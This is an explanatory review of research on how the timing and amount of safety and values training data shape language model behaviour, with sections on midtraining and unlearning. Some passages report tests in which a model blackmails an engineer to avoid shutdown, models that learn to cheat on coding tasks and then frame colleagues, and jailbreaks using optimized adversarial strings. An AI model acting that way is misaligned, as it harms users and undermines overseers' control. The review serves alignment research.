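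Sam and colleagues generated text from the finished models in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most probable. SafeBeam generates ten candidate continuations in parallel and discards the half with the highest predicted probability that the warning tag comes next.

The researchers tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some refusals, and after further fine-tuning on school math problems, to imitate a customer's harmless fine-tuning. In a harder test, they added a string of text to each harmful request. They optimized the string for each model to make it begin its answer with "Sure". The table shows which starting point for the safety data gave the lowest attack success rate.

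| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| With optimized text added | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues conclude in their January abstract that adding safety data earlier is generally better, most clearly after fine-tuning on mathematics. The table supports this for SafeBeam on ordinary requests, but not for most of the other tests. In a February revision, they report that even for the fine-tuned models, starting about 20% of the way through pretraining, rather than at the beginning, works best under ordinary sampling.

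The attack rates appear only in plots, but the scales give a rough idea of their size. The scale runs to 35% for the base models, 6% for the instruction-tuned models and 60% for the models fine-tuned on mathematics. Start time can therefore have changed the attack rate by only a few percentage points after instruction tuning. It could have had a larger effect after fine-tuning on mathematics, which seems to have undone much of the safety training in at least some models.

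Start time also changed how much safety data each model was trained on. The model that started at 0% had safety data mixed into all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60% had it in only the last 240 billion. If the mixture was otherwise the same, the first model received 2.5 times as much. All three models received safety data until the end of pretraining, so recency is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

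The amount of data could by itself explain why SafeBeam worked best with a start at 0%. The method depends on the model having learned where the warning tag belongs, and the model with the 0% start was trained on the most tags. The amount of data could also explain another result. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe web text from harmful text using the models' activations, and it did better with an earlier start, especially for models whose training data included tags. The differences were small. In the middle layer of the base models, scores ranged from about 0.66 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

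The amount of safety data doesn't as easily explain why starting at 20% or 60% was safest under ordinary sampling, since those models saw less of it than the model that started at 0%. Sam and colleagues take this as a sign that timing matters beyond quantity, and suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts before it trains on safety data. But tagged pages still contain harmful text, so the model that started at 0% had also trained on the largest amount of it, and ordinary sampling doesn't use the tags to steer away from such text.

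The result could also be due to chance. Sam and colleagues report variation over five seeds, but according to their appendix these are five samples of text from each model. They don't mention repeating any pretraining runs, and a single run took about a week on 32 graphics processors. If start time made no difference, one of the two later starts would still be the safest of the three about two-thirds of the time. The agreement between the base and instruction-tuned models adds little evidence, because each instruction-tuned model was built on one of the base models.

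### Documents about how AI systems behave

A model might also learn how to behave from text about AI in its training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, they added synthetic news stories, research papers, film plots and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the tokens in both phases.

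To measure the effect, they wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model selects the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that vary the wording and the order of the answers. A model that guessed at random would score 50%. The table gives the rates before post-training.

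| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues generated the documents in the last two rows from the questions in the first column, with about 2,800 of each kind per question, which comes close to teaching to the test. The second column is therefore better evidence that the good examples taught something general. The ordinary model's 45% is close to chance, so the documents may have given the model a preference where it hardly had one, rather than correcting a bad one.

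Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and tested them with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the questions with matching documents, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25 but was still large. However, the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test is about deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap.

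These four models differ in their data, so comparing them can't show the effect of timing. To test timing, Tice and colleagues trained more models that received the synthetic documents only late, either in midtraining (the last 9% of training) or in an extra phase after it (the last 1%). The late models were trained on about 500 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that received them throughout.

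After post-training, the model that saw good examples throughout had a misalignment rate of 13.2%, and the model that saw them only in the extra phase had a rate of 15.2%. Tice and colleagues don't state which system prompt these figures refer to. The second model got nearly the same result with a tenth of the documents, all placed last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study that trained a language model on documents about compassion, cites this work as finding late placement "somewhat less effective". The late-placement model did have the higher rate, but it had also seen far fewer documents.

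Before post-training, the documents had a larger effect on models that saw them only in midtraining than on models that saw them throughout, for good and bad examples alike. The second group saw the same documents in midtraining, plus ten times as many earlier, so it should have changed the most if each document simply added to the effect. Recency can't explain the difference, since both groups saw documents in midtraining. Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation.

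A model that saw documents about badly behaved AI throughout was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better after it, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read a lot about bad behavior represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. When they added such documents late, some models stayed worse after post-training. So these documents may help or harm the finished model depending on when they appear, though the amount of them also differed.

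A pretraining run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which was too much compute for Tice and colleagues to repeat any run with another seed. Their error bars show only variation between versions of the prompt. They argue that training is stable across seeds, citing van der Wal and colleagues and Michaelov and colleagues. Those studies support this for average performance, but not for tests of gender bias, which are closer to what Tice and colleagues measure. Seed noise could easily account for a difference of two points, though probably not one of 25.

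### Equal amounts of safety data, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come much closer to a matched comparison in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an AI to follow, and had a language model use it to comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments average 53 tokens and are in the first person, as if an assistant with those values were reading along. Together they add 2.7 billion tokens to the 500 billion in the pretraining data.

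Minder and colleagues trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in midtraining, when the learning rate was falling. They repeated the documents in the second model's midtraining to give the comments context, but calculated the loss only on the comments. Both models therefore learned to predict the same tokens. They then went through the same fine-tuning, on answers written in the style of the comments.

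Minder and colleagues tested the models on questions about the constitution, attempts to get them to comply with harmful requests (jailbreaks), and moral dilemmas unlike anything in the safety data. In one dilemma, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them so patients can still get the drug. The table shows how much better the early model did than the late one at two model sizes.

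| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Harder questions about the constitution | about 7 points | 14 points |
| Resisting jailbreaks | no better, or slightly worse | no better, or slightly worse |

The larger late model chose about as badly in the dilemmas as a model that had never seen the comments. This result is hard to reconcile with Betker's view, because the early and late models had the same training targets but behaved very differently. Minder and colleagues conclude that a developer can't easily add deep values to a model after pretraining.

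The two models differed in more than timing. The early model learned to predict each document and its comment together, while the late model learned the documents first and the comments later. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, Minder and colleagues kept the comments throughout pretraining but removed the loss on harmful documents. The model then did little better on the constitution than one without any comments. Learning the comments along with the text they refer to may therefore matter more than learning them early. To test this, researchers could train the late model on new documents with comments and calculate the loss on both.

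The falling learning rate may also have weakened the effect of the comments added late in training, although they made the model at least as resistant to jailbreaks as the one that saw comments early. Minder and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their finding that the advantage grows with model size is based on two sizes.

The early model's advantage in the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning answers that had the same style and values as the comments. With the original answers to the same prompts, it lost most of its lead. Data from early in pretraining can thus affect a finished model a lot or very little, depending on later training.

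To see whether the differences would last, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models got worse at following the constitution and at the dilemmas, but those that had seen comments from the start stayed ahead. This fits the result of the matched music experiment. The models also became less resistant to jailbreaks, and here early comments gave no clear protection. On one set of direct harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20 and 60%. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% for every model.

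Sam and colleagues most emphasize the benefit of introducing safety data early in pretraining. The benefit was clearest in how well models resisted harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, but the models that started early had also seen more safety data. When Minder and colleagues equalized the amount, the benefit did not appear. This counts against Sam and colleagues' conclusion but does not directly refute it, because the two groups used different safety data and different fine-tuning. Still, the amount of safety data now looks like a simpler explanation than its timing.

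The effects of late safety data don't have to wear off quickly, either. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained existing base models on about 200 million tokens of written-out reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 4.9%. The models kept most of their resistance after fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples. Zhao and colleagues did not try the same data earlier in pretraining, where it might have worked even better, but their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training must start early to last.

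Once the amount of safety data is taken into account, there is little evidence that it has to come early for a model to refuse harmful requests. The evidence is stronger for values that a model must apply in unfamiliar situations, but it comes mainly from two pairs of runs by Minder and colleagues. It also conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that a small amount of late data was nearly as good as a large amount throughout training. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents describe AIs making almost the same choices as in the test, while Minder and colleagues' comments are about ordinary web pages, so the model has to generalize further. To test this, researchers would have to vary the kind, amount and timing of the documents separately. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) varies the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, but always adds the documents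 after pretraining.

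## Values taught before fine-tuning and reversed by later data

Fine-tuning examples can't cover every situation a model will meet, and the examples a developer provides may be consistent with several motives. Some developers try to fill these gaps with alignment midtraining. Before fine-tuning, they train the model on documents that describe how an AI should behave and why, hoping this will shape what it learns from the examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested how well this works and how easily later data undoes it.

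### Two motives for the same choice

The experiment uses an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign trading voyages to crews by one of two rules. The first rule is to maximize profit, which means choosing the crew with the lowest total price, because each voyage pays a fixed sum. The second is a charter that ignores price and gives the voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with three further criteria to break ties. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires.

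The two rules can lead to the same choice. In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest charges 405 coins in total, and the next cheapest charges 510. Kest is also the only one of the five crews with a skill of at least 4. Kest is the correct choice under both rules, so the answer doesn't show which rule the dispatcher follows.

Baines and colleagues trained each model in three stages. In the first, midtraining, one model trained on synthetic memos, incident reports, oral histories and other documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another trained on the same kinds of documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers mixed each set with an equal amount of general text, and trained a control model on general text alone. All three models then went through the same instruction tuning, on 100 million tokens.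 Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments, going through the set twice. In the basic version of this stage, every assignment was ambiguous, like the one with Kest.

The base models were two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion. To find out which motive a model had learned, the researchers gave it new assignments in which following the charter meant choosing a more expensive crew, at about one and a half times the lowest price on average. The table shows the results for the largest model after training on 190 million tokens of documents, counting all four passes. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

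| Midtraining documents | Fine-tuning examples | Charter's choice | Cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| None (control) | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 5% | 92% |
| Charter | 2% favor profit | 13% | 82% |
| None (control) | 2% favor profit | 5% | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favor the charter | 38% | 46% |
| None (control) | 2% favor the charter | 77% | 9% |

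When fine-tuned on only ambiguous examples, the two models followed the motive from their own documents in 90% and 92% of cases. Both had the same fine-tuning, so the documents largely determined what they learned from it. This shows how much earlier data can affect what a model learns later, but it isn't an order effect, because the two models had different datasets.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with assignments in which the two rules disagree and the answer follows the rule the documents did not teach. The share of choices that matched the documents fell from 90% to 13% for the charter model and from 92% to 46% for the profit model.

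Compared with the control model, the charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 53 points with ambiguous examples but by only 8 with contrary ones. The profit documents raised the share of profit choices by 37 points in both cases, from 55% to 92% with ambiguous examples and from 9% to 46% with contrary ones. The claim in the paper's abstract that contrary data "erases the effects" of midtraining is therefore too strong, at least for this model. In the 27-billion-parameter model, however, contrary examples cut the profit documents' advantage from 37 points to 6. The researchers trained most combinations only once, so the largest model's resistance could be a fluke.

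Adding more documents hardly helped. After training on a billion tokens about the charter (four passes over 250 million), the largest model still made the charter's choice only 17% of the time when its fine-tuning included the contrary examples. No matching test used a billion tokens about profit.

The charter model retained what it had learned about the charter. With or without the contrary examples, it scored about equally well on a quiz about the charter's rules, recited them about as often when asked how it would pick a crew, and stated a preference for following rules over making money about as often. A developer who only talked to the two models would probably not have noticed that the one trained on contrary examples now usually chose the cheapest crew. The contrary examples also made the model follow the charter less often as the cost of doing so rose, whereas the model with only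 ambiguous fine-tuning followed it at about the same rate whatever the cost.

### Later or more direct?

The reversal is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the fine-tuning examples fit both rules and only the 164 contrary ones favor either. Suppose a dispatcher following either rule makes the choice that rule calls for 95% of the time. Each contrary example then multiplies the odds in favor of the profit motive by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so eight are enough to overturn odds of a billion to one against it. For the Bayesian learner described earlier, this would hold wherever in training the examples came, so a reversal like this one doesn't require a recency effect.

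But the charter documents also contained evidence. Roughly half of the about 48,000 documents worked through a specific assignment, so there were well over a hundred worked cases for every contrary example. Each case in a document must have influenced the model much less than a fine-tuning example did.

One possible reason is that the fine-tuning examples came later. Another is that they were more direct, since they demonstrated the tested task in the test's own format. The documents explain that nothing outside the charter may decide an assignment, but they were written by models whose instructions avoided naming and rejecting the profit rule. Probably few of the documents show a dispatcher turning down a cheaper crew for the charter's sake, which is the choice in the test. The learning rate was also ten times higher in fine-tuning than in midtraining, although the two rates aren't directly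 comparable because fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights.

Another experiment fits the Bayesian account less well. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on a mixture in which 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favored the charter and 10% favored profit. For a Bayesian learner choosing between only two motives, the evidence for each would cancel out, and the learner would keep the motive from its documents. Instead, the mixture removed most of the effect of midtraining. This could be because the fine-tuning data came later or was more direct, or because the model learned a compromise between the two rules.

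The researchers did not reverse the stages, so they can't tell whether the 164 contrary examples changed the model's choices because they came later or because they were more direct. They could test this by moving those examples ahead of the documents and leaving only ambiguous examples for the end. Directness would be the better explanation if the model still chose the cheapest crew, and lateness if it followed the charter.

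The timing of the documents did vary for a 12-billion-parameter model, which trained on them before any instruction tuning in one version and after 90% of it in another. The results appear only in a plot. Every version ended with the same ambiguous fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't test whether the documents could override contrary examples by coming after them.

In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence on the placement of documents. They trained models on synthetic documents that describe invented companies, people and AI systems as real. In one version, they trained a post-trained model on the documents. In another, called grafting, they trained the base model on them and added the resulting parameter changes to the post-trained model. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter model. The last column shows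 how much higher a probability the model assigns to the existence of real things than to the existence of made-up things that the documents never mention.

| Version | Belief in things invented in the documents | Gap between real and made-up things (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 25% | 87 |
| Documents after post-training | 95% | 31 |
| Grafting | 98% | 70 |

Both methods taught the intended belief, but training on the documents last did much more damage to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Grafting adds two changes that both start from the base model, so it leaves out the interaction that the bracket measures and is not the same as reversing the order. Nutter and colleagues therefore also trained a model on the documents first and then on instructions. On several consistency tests, this model was closer to the grafted model than to the one trained on the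 documents last. Order may affect the side effects of such documents more than the belief itself.

Grafting sometimes worked less well than training on the documents last. In a test with documents describing an unusual behavior that the model was supposed to adopt, a 70-billion-parameter grafted model scored 43 out of 100 for showing that behavior, compared with 75 when the documents came last. None of these comparisons included later examples that contradict the documents.

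### Rules that fine-tuning does not demonstrate

Developers also hope that midtraining will teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models only on assignments in which the dispatcher follows the charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. In these assignments, two of the charter's seven criteria, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers, never decided the answer. The control model learned the other five criteria as well as the charter model did, so the documents were unnecessary for those five.

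On assignments where the two missing criteria decided the answer, the documents raised the largest model's success rate from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. Despite these substantial gains, the largest model still got nearly half wrong.

Part of the gain came from demonstrations inside the documents. Some documents worked through cases involving the two missing criteria. When the researchers replaced these with general descriptions of the same total length, the gain shrank in both models. In a separate experiment with the 12-billion-parameter model, they removed the worked cases for all seven criteria and fine-tuned on ambiguous examples. The model then made the charter's choice 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the worked cases and 22% for the control. All the documents came at the same point in training, so these results support the view that directness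 matters.

Later data can also weaken a rule without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about Python 4, a fictional version of the programming language, and then on solved problems that demonstrated four of its unusual rules. The documents also describe four other rules, which none of the solutions needed. The table shows how often the models followed these other rules in problems designed to require them.

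| Model | Before the solved problems | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| 31 billion parameters | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| About 110 billion parameters | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The kind of later training also mattered. Using the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the researchers replaced the last stage of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments. The charter documents then gave the model only an 8-point advantage over the control in following the charter. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage was 34 points according to the paper's text, or 20 according to its full results table.

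The model's starting habits may explain the difference. Before this stage, the charter model already chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the right crew under the charter. On ambiguous assignments, choosing by price earns the full reward, so training can reinforce the habit. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases from the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

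### When the effect of the documents lasts

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reported much stronger results in *Model Spec Midtraining*, according to Baines and colleagues, who repeated parts of the work. In that study, a model first trains on documents explaining a model specification, which is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Fine-tuning then demonstrates the behavior. The main test gives a model acting as an agent a chance to do something harmful in pursuit of its goal. For Qwen2.5-32B, the reported rate of harmful actions was 68% at the start, 48% after fine-tuning alone, and 5% after training on the documents and then fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues measured 67%, 48% and 3% on the released models, so the benefit of the documents is probably real.

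They then replaced some of the good fine-tuning answers with bad ones here too. With 2% bad answers, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in their own models trained on the documents and from 44% to 65% in those trained without them, so the documents still cut the rate by about half. With 20% bad answers, the model trained on the documents was back at 67%. A second model, Qwen3-32B, returned to its starting rate of 51% only when 80% of the answers were bad.

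The documents' effect probably withstood the 2% of contrary examples better than the charter documents' effect did because the other 98% of the examples supported it. In the dispatch experiment, the other 98% were neutral. The content of the rest of the later data may therefore matter more than the percentage of contrary examples.

Baines and colleagues also asked whether documents change what a model learns from fine-tuning or simply have an effect of their own. They used another of Li and colleagues' experiments, in which the documents connect a taste for cream cheese either with affordability or with America, and fine-tuning demonstrates only the taste for cream cheese. For a score that measures how much the model values affordability, or America, they calculated

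(documents and fine-tuning − fine-tuning only) − (documents only − neither)

In six of the twelve cases (six models, two values each), the documents clearly had a larger effect when fine-tuning followed them. A seventh case showed the same pattern marginally. This gives some support to Li and colleagues, but the effect was inconsistent. The model with the strongest result for affordability showed no clear effect for America, and another model showed the reverse.

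In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a setting closer to commercial training. They trained base models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and on stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary conversations. In a test where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

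The benefit persisted through reinforcement learning. However, Kutasov and colleagues chose tasks that reward harmless behavior, so this stage pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can become misaligned in other ways, such as by framing a colleague. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by first training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that present such cheating as acceptable and useful to developers. The model expressed this view in conversation and defended it when challenged. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, while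 the other models' scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same method worked when the documents introduced a new association between cheating and particular ethical views. Models that then learned to cheat also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations fairly predictably but do not easily override existing ones. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds some support for the first part of this conclusion. In that study, models fine-tuned on risky advice in German or in Shakespearean English carried the style over to other contexts. Midtraining limited how far the misalignment spread, but an instruction in the fine-tuning prompts limited it more.

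Results are mixed when later training neither supports nor opposes what the earlier documents taught. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained models about the size of o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents about good or bad AI behavior, then gave them reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, without any safety training. On questions much like the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. On more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the two did not differ consistently. OpenAI used only about 340 million tokens of documents and notes that using more, or starting earlier, might work better.

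A smaller study found that later training on unrelated data can remove most of the benefit. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either documents or question-and-answer pairs that favor animal welfare. They then trained it on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows scores on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals.

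| Unrelated examples afterwards | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first 2,500 examples removed most of the documents' advantage, and the rest disappeared because the model trained on question-and-answer pairs caught up. The model trained on documents had also been given 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, compared with 0.19 million for the other model, so its initial advantage may not have come from the documents' format. Some of the benefit did last in another comparison, where a model trained on documents about animals became more compassionate towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after instruction tuning.

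Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that training order may explain why their effect faded while the one that Tice and colleagues found lasted. They say they added documents to models that had already been instruction-tuned, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. But in the experiment where Brazilek and Tidmarsh offer this explanation, they report starting from a base model, and instruction tuning greatly reduced compassion there too. The amount of data could also explain the difference, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a few thousand documents, far fewer than Tice and colleagues.

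## The same fine-tuning stages in different orders

Most of the experiments on values and safety changed the amount or kind of data along with its timing. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, changed only the position of one dataset among four fine-tuning stages. They then used the same procedure to make each model forget that dataset, and the results were very different across models.

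### What unlearning assumes about order

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. A developer may need to do this when someone asks for their personal data to be deleted, or when some of the data turns out to be copyrighted. Retraining without those examples would work but costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for a cheaper procedure with the same result. Yu and colleagues call this goal retrain equivalence. It requires the unlearned model's predictions to differ from a retrained model's by less than a small tolerance, on average over a test set.

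Yu and colleagues point out that this goal assumes behavior is "determined only by the multiset of training data". This is the narrower sense of Betker's claim, which counts repetitions but ignores order. If the assumption is false, a procedure that uses the data to be forgotten but not the order of training may work on one model and fail on another trained on the same dataset.

Yu and colleagues study methods that use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training step to raise the loss on that data. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same, but its gradients shrink as an answer becomes less probable than it was under the starting model. SimNPO is a variant that doesn't compare against the starting model.

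### Moving the safety data

The four datasets were general instructions, facts about invented authors, worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and about 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues kept the first three in a fixed order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. They restarted the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule at every stage, so each model had the same examples, repetitions and settings. They did this with three Llama and two Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, then used one training pass to remove the refusals.

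The scores in the table show how far the average log probability of a refusal fell under gradient ascent, so a higher score means more forgetting. With natural logarithms, a score of 7.89 means that the probability fell to about 1/2,700 of its earlier value, and a score of 0.18 means that it fell by about 16%.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
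| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

In every column, the model that learned the refusals last forgot them least. If position made no difference, this would happen in all five columns about one time in 1,000. Yu and colleagues call this pattern a recency effect. It also appeared in all five models with NPO. With SimNPO, it appeared in the three Llama models but in neither Qwen model, although the paper's text mentions only the smaller Qwen model as an exception.

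The other positions follow no clear pattern. Under gradient ascent, three of the five models forgot refusals learned third faster than those learned first, despite having learned them more recently. In the largest Qwen model, refusals learned last became more probable during removal. The score averages over the target phrase and 20 rewordings of it, so making the exact phrase less probable may have made some of the rewordings more probable.

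Yu and colleagues trained most of these models only once, but they repeated the experiment with four seeds for the smallest Qwen model. The uncertainty ranges were narrow for the first few removal steps and then widened, so even models trained in the same order became less alike. The recency effect held for this model at every learning rate they tried, but it held for a small Llama model only at the higher rates.

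### How different were the models beforehand?

The models may have behaved differently before the removal began. A model that has just learned to refuse is probably more confident in its refusals than one that has since trained on something else, and confidence slows gradient ascent. For a token with probability p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is a hundredth as large at a probability of 0.999 as at 0.9. This could produce much of the recency effect without any hidden difference between the models.

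This can't be the whole explanation, because in the two smaller Llama families, Yu and colleagues found pairs of models that started with nearly identical predictions, on both the refusals and the data to be kept, but still diverged during removal. This is the paper's most informative result for the strictest reading of Betker's claim, since two models that looked alike responded differently to the same further training. The music experiment on early exposure showed a similar latent difference.

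The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy from unlearning varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on where refusal training came in the order. Under gradient ascent, the range was 24 points for the largest Llama model and 28 for the largest Qwen. But accuracy rose after unlearning in all four versions of that Llama model, by 12 to 36 points. The version trained on refusals last gained the most, and before unlearning it may have been declining to answer or ignoring the required answer format.

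The table of results lists only changes in mathematics accuracy, and a difference in changes doesn't show that two models ended with different accuracies. If one model had started at 10% and another at 34%, and both had ended at 46%, the changes would also differ by 24 points. The refusal scores have less of this problem, since a model that has just learned a phrase and loses only 16% of its probability must still assign it a fairly high probability.

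Order also affected whether removing a response suppressed its meaning or only its wording. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 harmful requests, each with one refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. They taught the three kinds of response in all six possible orders, then removed one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became improbable. In the two orders where the removed wording had been taught first, the other compliant wording also became less probable than the refusal. The result is only suggestive because the test used just 40 prompts, but a developer who checked only the removed wording would miss the difference.

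### Why the gap grows

The two-weight model from the section on forgetting shows what can go wrong. Task A requires w₁ = 1, and task B requires w₁ + w₂ = 0. Training on A and then B ends at (0.5, −0.5), while training on B and then A ends at (1, 0). Suppose a developer then removes A by gradient ascent on the loss (w₁ − 1)², with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step multiplies the distance between w₁ and 1 by 1.1.

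| Removal steps | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 10 | (−0.30, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 20 | (−2.36, −0.5) | (1, 0) |

Neither model ever reaches the target of (0, 0), where a model retrained on B alone would stay. The model that learned A last never moves, because its error on A is zero and so is its gradient. The other model passes w₁ = 0 after about seven steps, but its w₂ is still −0.5. Training on A and B together produced that value, and removing A can't change it.

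Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with more weights than examples. Each stage of training fits one dataset while a penalty keeps the weights close to their previous values. If two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and then go through the same gradient ascent, then

gap after t steps ≥ (1 + ρ)ᵗ × starting gap

where the gap is the distance between the two sets of weights, counting only the directions that affect predictions on the forgotten data. The number ρ is positive and depends on the learning rate, the forgotten data and the starting gap. In the example, ρ is 0.1 and the gap in w₁ grows from 0.5 to 3.36 in 20 steps. Once the two models' predictions are far enough apart, they can't both be close to those of a single retrained model.

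The theorem shows that gradient ascent amplifies differences between models, whether they come from training order or another source. Two models trained in the same order with different seeds would also start with a gap, and gradient ascent would widen it in the same way, as the smallest Qwen model's widening uncertainty ranges suggest. The recency effect is better evidence of something specific to order, because it usually favors the same position.

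Running gradient ascent for long enough ruins any model, so a guarantee about what eventually happens has limited practical importance. Yu and colleagues answer this objection with language-model experiments in which the curves separate within a few steps. They did not compare the results with retrained models, so the experiments show that the outcomes differ but not how far each is from the goal.

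The theorem covers only methods that use the forgotten data alone. It doesn't apply to methods that also train on the retained data, to models built from the start to make removal easier, or to certified procedures that need more access to the model or its data. In the two-weight example, mixing task B into the removal steps would push w₁ + w₂ back towards zero.

Unlearning also faces obstacles unrelated to order. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that removal can be impossible when two different datasets produce the same model. For example, if a learner stores only the smallest number it has seen, the datasets {3, 5} and {3, 9} both leave it with 3, but retraining without the 3 would give 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. No procedure that has only the model and the deleted number can give the right result in both cases. A learner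 that stored its whole dataset would avoid the problem, so the impossibility depends on what information training discards.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a trace of fine-tuning order in a model's activations, even when the model saw each example only once. A removal method might use such a trace to adjust for a model's history, but the methods that Yu and colleagues tested don't adjust for it.

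### Which set comes last

Order can also change what a model does immediately after fine-tuning, without any unlearning. Ung, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one general task, in both orders, in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024). Each dataset had 2,261 examples, and the scores are averages over three seeds. When the general task was school science questions, accuracy on a test of social bias was 97.7% if the bias data came last and 54.6% if it came first. Accuracy on the science questions hardly changed, at 76.2% when they came first and 77.6% when they came last.

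In all nine pairs of tasks, the safety task lost more from coming first than the general task did, although some of the differences were small. Ung and colleagues found that, for two of the three safety tasks, the loss function was more sharply curved around the trained model, which could make those skills easier to disturb. They measured the models right after the second task, so the experiment shows a large recency effect but not whether it would last if both orders were followed by the same final training phase.

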